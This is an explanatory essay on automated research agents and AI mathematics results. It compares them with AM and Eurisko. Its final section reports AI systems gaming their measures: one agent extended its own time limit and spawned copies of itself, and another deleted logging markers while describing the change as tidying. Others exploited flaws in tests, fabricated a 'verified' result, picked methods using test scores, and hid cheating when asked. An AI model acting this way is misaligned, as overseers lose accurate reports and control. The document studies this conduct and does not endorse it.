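Sakana AI released its AI Scientist in 2024. A person first gave the agent a template, a small working program for one kind of machine-learning experiment (Lu et al., *The AI Scientist*, 2024). The agent proposed changes to the program and rated each from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searched a database for earlier papers on the same idea, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote a paper. The agent picked the question, but the template limited what it could ask, much as the starting concepts limited AM.

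The second version needs no template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the first version's experiments were often "short-sighted", so the second version keeps a tree of attempts. Each branch is a modified version of an earlier program, and the agent builds on the branches that work best. People still set the topic. To test the system, the team chose a workshop at a machine-learning conference and picked three of the agent's papers to submit. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

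*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts from a research objective and a dataset, both supplied by a scientist. It runs other agents in parallel for up to 12 hours, some analyzing the data and others reading papers. These agents share a record of their findings, which Kosmos uses to plan its next round of work.

In Google's co-scientist, a scientist sets the goal and the system proposes hypotheses. The strongest mathematical agent of September and October 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model, which worked on problems OpenAI gave it.

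| System | Which question | Which experiment | How to judge | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | Agent, within a template | Agent | Agent | After a set number of rounds |
| AI Scientist-v2 (2025) | Agent, within a topic | Agent | Agent, then people chose papers | Limits on each stage |
| Co-scientist (2025) | Scientist sets the goal, system proposes hypotheses | System suggests, scientists decide | Tournament, then scientists | Limits on ideas and matches |
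| Kosmos (2025) | Scientist | Agent | Agent, then scientists | Up to 12 hours |
| OpenAI's model (2026) | OpenAI | Agent | Proof checker for many results, then mathematicians | When it has a proof, or gives up |

None of these systems has as much freedom as AM, which started with 115 concepts and no assigned topic. The first AI Scientist comes closest because it generated its own research questions, but they had to be about the program it was given.

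### How does the co-scientist rank ideas?

The co-scientist is the closest match to AM's agenda. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) outlines its code. A supervisor turns the scientist's goal into a research plan and queues a first task, to create some initial hypotheses. The system then repeatedly takes the next task from the queue and passes it to the agent responsible for that kind of work.

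One agent generates hypotheses, for example by having the language model simulate a debate between experts. Other agents criticize the hypotheses, combine the better ones, or look for near-duplicates. Each hypothesis enters a tournament with a starting rating of 1200. The system picks two hypotheses, preferring new ones and pairs with similar ratings, and the model simulates a debate between two scientists to decide which hypothesis is better.

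The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. After the match, A's rating changes by a fixed step size times the difference between its actual and expected scores, and B's changes by the same amount in the other direction.

Suppose the step size is 32, a common choice in chess. A and B each have an expected score of 0.5 in the first match, so when A wins, it rises to 1216 and B falls to 1184. A new hypothesis, C, then enters at 1200 and beats A. C's expected score was about 0.48, so it gains 16.7 points and A drops to 1199.3.

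Each match only moves points from one hypothesis to another, so the average of the three ratings is still 1200. The ratings therefore show which hypotheses the model prefers, but not whether any of them is good. The system would select a top five even if every hypothesis in the pool were poor.

AM's ratings depended on what it found in its examples, such as the pattern in squares that raised the Worth of primes. The co-scientist can search the literature, but its tournament ranks hypotheses by argument, without running experiments. Scientists can choose to run laboratory tests later. Some have gone well, including tests in which drugs the co-scientist had suggested for a form of leukemia inhibited cancer cells.

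AM and the co-scientist both have trouble detecting repetition. AM counted the same reason twice if it was worded differently. The co-scientist's outline includes a check for hypotheses already in the tournament, but it compares identification numbers and would miss the same idea in new words, so the system needs a separate agent to find near-duplicates.

They also stop for similar reasons. AM usually ran out of memory, and the co-scientist stops when it reaches a limit on the number of ideas or on the matches per idea. Neither has a rule for stopping when its results are no longer worth having.

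How well a tournament selects ideas depends on its judge. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a newer system that also uses Elo to rank ideas, based on their novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. When another language model compared its ideas with those of four rival systems on the same four qualities, EvoScientist won 82.5% of the comparisons on novelty and 64% on feasibility. But a system that selects ideas for these qualities should do well when a similar judge assesses the same qualities. The paper also notes that its selection favors more explicit ideas, because differences in their presentation are easier to assess. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer writing.

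People are not very reliable judges of untested ideas either. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a study of language-processing research, human reviewers agreed with one another about 56% of the time on which ideas were better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best language-model judge agreed with the reviewers about 53% of the time.

### Do the agents repeat themselves?

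The same study gives the clearest measurement of a stall. Si and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They listed earlier ideas in the prompt and asked the model to avoid them. They used software to compare the ideas and counted very similar ones as duplicates. Only about 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, were distinct. The share of new ideas fell as the model continued, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off.

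The AI Scientist had the same problem. Lu and colleagues reported that it often produced very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different underlying models. Eurisko had also spent much of its time in mathematics on concepts equivalent to ones it already had. Broad knowledge alone did not prevent repetition, since the AI Scientist's models were trained on a large part of the internet, while Eurisko contained about ten thousand items of knowledge.

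This is weaker evidence about present-day agents, because the model is from 2024 and only wrote ideas down, with no experimental results to learn from between ideas. AM's most productive steps came from surprises in its examples, such as the test for equality that almost always failed, and a model that never tests anything gets no such surprises.

The remaining ideas looked good at first. More than 100 language-processing researchers took part in the study, either writing ideas or reviewing them without knowing their source. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.6 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.8.

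In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well ideas from a language model worked in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a person or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Once the projects were done, scores for the model's ideas had dropped significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many of them. Systems that rank untested ideas therefore rely on judgments that can change a lot once the ideas are carried out.

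Some of the novelty was also false. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research proposals and papers and asked them to look for plagiarism. The experts found that 24% either paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. They checked these cases with the earlier papers' authors. Ordinary reviewers don't usually start by suspecting plagiarism, which may be why so much of it passes as new.

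In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the first AI Scientist on their own field, recommender systems, which suggest things like films. It searched for earlier work by keyword and labeled well-known ideas as new. HR had missed an earlier paper on refactorable numbers because it checked only one encyclopedia. The AI Scientist had access to a much larger database but searched it badly. Five of the AI Scientist's 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and its papers had a median of five references.

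Kosmos did better at staying productive. The scientists who worked with Mitchener and colleagues reported that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles, up to the 20 tested. There was therefore no sign of a stall within a run of about 12 hours, although the scientists themselves judged which findings were valuable.

Edison Scientific, the company that offers Kosmos, wrote that the system often goes down "rabbit holes" or pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. A statistical test can show that a pattern is probably real, but not whether it matters. The company's remedy is to run Kosmos several times on the same objective.

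### What did AI systems solve in 2026?

The mathematical results are much stronger than anything in those studies. On August 1, OpenAI reported solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried.

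The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down under these equations. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether this was possible for about 90 years, and the question was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

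This is one of the best-documented multi-day runs. The agents took 88 hours to produce the proof, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), up to 10,000 agents worked in groups on different approaches, and OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between the groups.

The run did not stall, but human help may have prevented a stall. If one group ran out of ideas, a researcher could bring it some from another group. Nobody has reported a run of the same size without such help, so we can't tell how much it mattered.

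It wasn't necessary for most of the later results. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the release. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for objects that break a rule.

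OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and had results to publish for about 9% of them. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each result took the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, still very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. As with Eurisko's chip designs, a low success rate matters less when each attempt uses few resources.

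The results also built on one another. One concerns the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the release cite this result. Another paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the release.

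Haase argued that a discovery program gets stuck unless it can build on its own products, and AM's operation for making numbers worked only once. OpenAI's model had no difficulty building on its own products, at least within a few weeks of work.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20 with the company's Claude models. djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

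### Did the systems choose these problems?

People chose nearly all the questions that present-day research agents have worked on. Willison (2026), in a post about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, quotes the company's explanation of how its September run began. OpenAI had heard rumors that a competitor had solved two Millennium problems, so it decided to try its new model on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The Clay Institute had drawn up the list of Millennium problems in 2000.

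The problems in the October release had similar origins. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another concerns how to build operations on a quantum computer, and Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that he and Greg Kuperberg posed it in 2007.

Mathematicians had spent years deciding that problems like these were worth solving, whereas AM and HR had to judge for themselves what was interesting. Thomas Bloom organizes some of this selection through his website on Paul Erdős's problems. He had to work out what Erdős meant when a statement was ambiguous. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that he hoped clearing away the obscure problems would leave a core of interesting and difficult ones. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site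 changed from open to solved, though some had been solved years before without anyone noticing.

BACON's users also did much of the work in advance, by choosing which columns of data to give it. But they knew which law they wanted BACON to find, whereas nobody knew how to solve the problems OpenAI gave its model. In some cases, people had even expected the wrong answer. Aaronson writes that the solution to his quantum problem was the opposite of what most researchers had predicted. So the people who posed these problems can't have put the answers in, which was the main suspicion about AM and BACON.

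The systems also made many smaller choices, such as which methods to try and, in some cases, which new concepts to define. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information so that errors show up, and the usual codes had not been enough for a proof.

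AM specialized in inventing concepts, but it had to decide whether each one was interesting in itself. An agent with a fixed problem can check whether a concept helps with the proof, which is much easier. Gangloff recommended judging new definitions in much the same way.

The agents may also have chosen some of the theorems. When an agent can't prove a conjecture, it has to decide which weaker version to attempt, and about 100 of the 372 results were special cases. The result about zeros above 7/8 may be an example. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so it's usually hard to tell whether the agent or a person picked the weaker version.

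By late November, people and AI systems were dividing the work in a new way. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and explained them. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) discusses a proof released by Anthropic, which settled a problem that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for the most famous open question in their field. People had posed both problems decades earlier.

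### Is solving problems the right goal?

On September 11, before most of these results, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration about how AI companies were using mathematics, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI systems can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

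The medalists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea, because such a problem was usually too hard for existing methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss the idea and simplify it until it was clear enough for a textbook. If a company can produce solutions in bulk, perhaps nobody will do this further work, and a solution becomes a less reliable sign that understanding has increased. The medalists warn that mass production of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

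Some of what they feared had happened by October. Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the new proofs when they were released. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she needed AI to help her read it. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a range of attitudes among mathematicians, from people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to people who want understanding and value solving problems as a means to it. He didn't want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their attitude is wrong.

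His own example still supports the medalists on one point. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process he discovered a useful fact about differences between powers. For example, the differences between the successive squares 1, 4, 9, 16 are 3, 5, 7, and the differences between those are always 2. He later understood that topic much better because he had found the pattern himself, and he would have learned less by looking up a proof.

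Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a different answer in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that understanding is what matters, but argued that people's idea of it has changed before. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting an AI system's output may take many people, and he doesn't consider that a flaw.

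This disagreement is partly about timing. If mathematicians work through the proofs over the next few years, the solutions may still add to understanding. Aaronson expects that people could use the ideas in all 372 papers for new purposes once they understood them. The zeta result had at least one follow-up paper within days. How often later work uses these results will be one sign of their lasting value, and HR's productivity measure was based on the same idea.

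Counting results won't show whether research agents stall. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the number of new papers doubled in under a year in some areas of mathematics, but that their value is hard to judge. Software security offers a partial comparison because people in that field rate discoveries. Reports of security flaws also increased, but the more severe kinds generally increased less, and the number of flaws known to have been exploited by attackers grew much more slowly than the total.

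The medalists were criticizing a goal that the companies, not an agent, had chosen. The model did what its developers wanted, so this wasn't drift of the kind seen in AM's repeated compositions. But the risk is similar, because a measure that once correlated with something valuable can stop doing so when a system becomes very good at raising the measure.

### Does a reliable checker explain the difference?

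One explanation for the success in mathematics is that a computer can check a proof. An agent that proposes research topics has no such test, so it can spend a long time on ideas that only sound good. A comparison within one system, Kosmos, gives some support for this. Independent scientists found that about 86% of its statements based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82% of those based on the literature. Statements that interpreted the findings are harder to check, and 58% of them were accurate.

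An agent may have benefited from checkers during training even if it doesn't use one during a run. TechSpot explains that AI companies increasingly train models on tasks with a clear pass or fail, such as proofs and computer programs, because the models can learn from many corrected attempts.

Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. For the other 58%, the model wrote an ordinary argument. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. The model's unchecked work was therefore often good enough, so a checker during the run can't be the whole explanation.

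The older programs needed more than a checker. HR had a theorem prover but still needed a weighted score to decide what was worth pursuing. Eurisko could test its fleets in simulated battles but eventually ran out of things to try. Lean, like HR's prover, can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is important.

The supply of questions seems to be at least as important. A model that uses the same trick on ten different problems may get ten theorems, but proposing the same research idea ten times adds nothing after the first. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favorite technique of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another, had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems supplied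 much of the variety that the idea generators lacked.

So the old stall recurs most clearly when a model has to keep inventing questions without testing any of them. There is little sign of it when people supply the questions and the agent can check whether it has succeeded. But the 2026 models were also far more capable than the ones Si and colleagues tested, which may also explain the difference. To separate the causes, researchers could give one of the newer models a proof checker and let it choose its own problems. Mathematicians could then compare its problems with ones from existing lists, without knowing which were which.

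Checkers can also influence which questions people ask. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection maintained by the research group Epoch AI, contains unsolved problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board reviewed. But Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a problem can be included only if a computer can verify the solution. That rule is sensible for a test of AI systems, but if research in general followed it, research would move towards questions that are easy to check without anyone having to decide that those were the best ones.

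The supply of famous problems is limited as well. If AI systems continued to solve 32 of djbinder's top 100 every six months, the other 68 would last about a year. They will probably last longer, because they are likely to be harder. But eventually people will have to pose new problems much faster than they used to, or let the agents pose them.

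## Do present-day research agents game their measures?

They do, and in 2026 one model did it so often that its testers could not reliably measure its abilities. A proof checker or test suite keeps an agent on task only if the agent can't pass it without doing the work. Eurisko's rule H59 raised its own Worth without discovering anything, and several recent systems have raised their scores in similar ways.

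*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Sixteen are new and come directly from the researchers involved. The paper argues that language models still exploit flawed measures, although they have much of the common sense that older systems lacked. These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, because people mostly remember and pass on the striking cases.

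### Agents that edited their own limits and logs

In the earliest well-known case involving a research agent, from 2024, Sakana AI's AI Scientist had to run its machine-learning experiments within a time limit. The paper, *The AI Scientist*, reports that when some experiments ran over, the agent tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, its code kept launching new copies of itself until a person stepped in. Lu and colleagues could see these edits in the code and recommended running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited storage and internet access.

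This was only partly like H59, because the time limit was a restriction and not a score. Like Eurisko, the agent could edit code meant to restrain it, a problem Lenat had addressed by giving Eurisko a protected level.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a closer parallel. The system consists of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of these agents and branches new versions from them, so it can develop several lines at once (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). In one experiment, the developers wanted to stop the agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, such as one for running tests. They checked for false reports using special markers in the agents' logs.

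Agent 114 removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The check could then no longer detect false reports, so the agent got a high score without solving the problem. The developers could trace this to a particular change in its code. A comment beside the change made it sound like routine tidying, describing it as using a "structured format instead of text markers".

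H59 had added false entries to Eurisko's records, while agent 114 removed true ones, and neither changed the scoring formula. The developers hid the check's code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming happened more often when the agents could see it. The system could also make real progress on the problem. Agent 96, which came from a line that had improved the logging, scored 1.67 without gaming the check.

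Dharna and colleagues describe a case even closer to H59's false signatures. A program called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. It was meant to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments describing a puzzle as needing advanced skills, even when the code was simple, and the second model copied these descriptions into its labels. The researchers discovered this while testing the system with only three starting puzzles, and fixed it by hiding the comments from the second model.

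### When the test has a hole in it

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrites calculations from the machine-learning library PyTorch as kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The system combined a language model with evolutionary search and scored each kernel by speed if its output was correct. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

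Outside users then tried the kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test code. In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel skip the check for correct output. Without that check, a speed measurement is meaningless, because a kernel can run extremely fast if it doesn't do the calculation. Sakana acknowledged the problem within days, tightened its tests and said it would revise its claims.

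Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar search for mathematics. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a checker scores the program's output. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple example in which the program outputs the centers of some circles. The checker rejects badly formed answers, calculates the radius the centers allow, and returns it as the score. AlphaEvolve can change the program in any way that increases the radius.

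Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) they report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the setup instead of finding a real solution. Some of their checkers tested a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on the judgment of cheap language models, which made mistakes.

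To illustrate the first weakness, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, but the checker tests only 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (*x* − 0.3)(*x* − 0.4) passes because it is zero at 0.3 and 0.4 and positive at the other tested points, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.35. Adding more test points narrows the gaps, but a search that runs long enough may still find a function that is negative only between them. Calculating the function's exact minimum would fix the problem.

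Tao and his colleagues concluded that designing a good checker was critical to finding new results. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve still rediscovered most of the best-known constructions for their 67 problems and improved on several.

### How often does it happen?

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published some of the first useful rates in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which fits what happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine when its developers left their check visible. Combining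 the two sets gives a rate of about 4% (47 of 1,215 runs), which obscures the much higher rate on the tasks most like research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% for o3, because it excludes unsuccessful runs. If agents succeeded in 25 of 100 attempts, for example, 16% would mean that four of those 25 successes involved cheating. For someone relying on the results, though, the share of successes that involved cheating matters more than the share of all runs.

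In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model exploited the submission process to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the number of tasks at over 100. The result depended mainly on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

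| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly, and discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR also warned that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

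Some developers use impossible tasks, because a model can pass these only by gaming them. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no special instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 13.3% | 24.0% |
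| Same, told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model gamed the tasks less often in every row, but the instruction not to hack had mixed effects. Opus 4.6 gamed the computer-use tasks more often when given that instruction. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5%, so each may come from 40 runs. If so, the first row shows a difference of only three runs. These rates also don't measure how often a model games ordinary research tasks, most of which have an honest solution.

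The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the exercise. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) reported explicit gaming by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

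Cases have also come up in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, although at low absolute rates. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When a user challenged the claim, the model found that its script had inserted the known target value, which the integral had never produced.

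OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, apparently did better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and scored 0.0% on a test that tempted models to cheat on hard problems. But Transformer quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehavior had gone from a high rate to about zero. A model can learn to avoid the temptations its developers know about without becoming reliable elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

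### Papers that look better than the research

An agent can inflate its results without changing test code. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this in two systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it already. The system has to design a method for predicting whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a string of colored shapes. A rule might, for example, require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

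One experiment tested whether the systems would choose convenient benchmarks. Each had to pick four of 20 datasets, which came in five levels of difficulty and had names that gave no hint of their level. Random choice would make about 20% of the picks from the easiest level. The AI Scientist-v2 made 18% of its picks from that level when it had no further information, and 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. These percentages cover only the proposals that named specific datasets, which were 308 of 1,000 in the first condition and 350 of 1,000 in the second.

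A dataset with a high previous score leaves little room for improvement, so this preference does more to make a paper's accuracy look high than to help the new method beat earlier ones. In 779 of 945 runs (82%), Agent Laboratory simply took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

To find out whether the systems looked at test answers in advance, the researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the answers at random. A method that had not seen the answers could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. In 20 runs of each system, they found no case of training on the test data. But in five runs the AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and it reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs and did not mention the change in its papers. The AI Scientist-v2's papers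 sometimes left it out as well.

The researchers found no sign that the systems picked whichever measure of accuracy made them look best. In one set of ten runs, Agent Laboratory reported only the less flattering of two measures, apparently because that measure came first in the instructions.

The clearest problem was selective reporting. Machine-learning researchers normally fit a method to training data, use separate validation data to choose between versions, and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects to choose from. In the original set, the projects that did best in training and validation also did best on the test. The researchers then reversed the test scores and left everything else the same. Each percentage below comes from 200 trials:

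| Project the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to choose among methods. This inflates results even when the paper reports every score correctly. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests them on 1,000 examples. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 71.7% on average, so a paper that reports only that method will overstate its accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. The overstatement grows with the number of methods tested.

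The reversed set is somewhat artificial, since a project with excellent validation scores and terrible test scores might make a careful researcher suspect a mistake. Preferring another project could then be reasonable, but that project's test score would no longer be a fair final measurement. The fault also lies with the systems' developers, who gave the selection step access to the test scores, so the agents did not have to find a loophole.

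Some inflated claims are just errors. In one experiment that Beel and colleagues examined, the AI Scientist was supposed to compare four values of a setting but kept it at 2 throughout, so the results were invalid. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of automated experiments, and their system reported 19 discoveries. After outside review, code inspection and replication attempts, they judged only six both minimally sound and new. A reader of a finished paper can't easily tell whether a false result came from gaming or a mistake.

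### Do these cases have the same cause as H59?

Like Eurisko, the AI CUDA Engineer, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce many variants, score them and build on the successful ones, so a variant that exploits a flaw has the same advantage that H59 had. Eurisko made its variants through simple edits and usually broke long pieces of code, but the newer systems use language models, which can rewrite a whole logging system and leave it working.

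Training is a likelier cause of METR's results, because o3 and Sol were not competing against altered copies of themselves during the tests. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models will settle on unintended solutions that score well. A model that earned rewards for shortcuts in training may look for shortcuts in new tasks. AISI also suspects that training methods have a large effect, since cheating in its tests did not simply increase with capability.

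The two causes need different repairs. Lenat could find and delete H59 because it was a single rule, but a tendency learned in training isn't stored as a single rule that someone could delete. It can also produce a different trick for each task. Fixing the test that Sol exploited would make that test more accurate, but the model might exploit another one.

### Are they just bugs in the test code?

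Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, looked at Sakana's results and concluded that the company's code was subtly wrong. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* quotes him and calls the cause a bug. On this view, saying that an AI system cheated makes an ordinary programming mistake sound mysterious. Beyer was right that the test code had a flaw, and there is no need to assume that the system intended to deceive anyone.

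But searching for high scores makes a bug in the test much more damaging. Suppose one kernel in 1,000 triggers a bug that makes it look extremely fast. A programmer who writes ten kernels has about a 1% chance of running into it. A system that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find it, and will then choose that kernel over all those whose speed was measured correctly. Sakana said in a statement that the combination of evolutionary search and language models had led its system to find ways around the tests.

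A more capable search can also expose bugs that had been harmless for years. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack from rewards based on a language model's judgments. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, and it appeared to succeed in 40% of attempts. The researchers found that it usually stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then took on random appearances, and the test counted a success when one looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this loophole.

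The bug explanation fits the AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve best. It is less convincing for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agent removed markers it had been told to leave alone. It hardly applies to Sol's false claim about the equation, because the only check on that claim was the person reading the draft, not a faulty test.

### Can the models' own words give them away?

Eurisko could not explain H59's trick, but present-day models write out much of their reasoning, and people can question them afterwards. METR asked o3 ten times whether a strategy like the ones it had used followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. So o3 could identify such shortcuts as unwanted when asked, but it had still used them.

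AISI's later tests give less reason to rely on such answers. Models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

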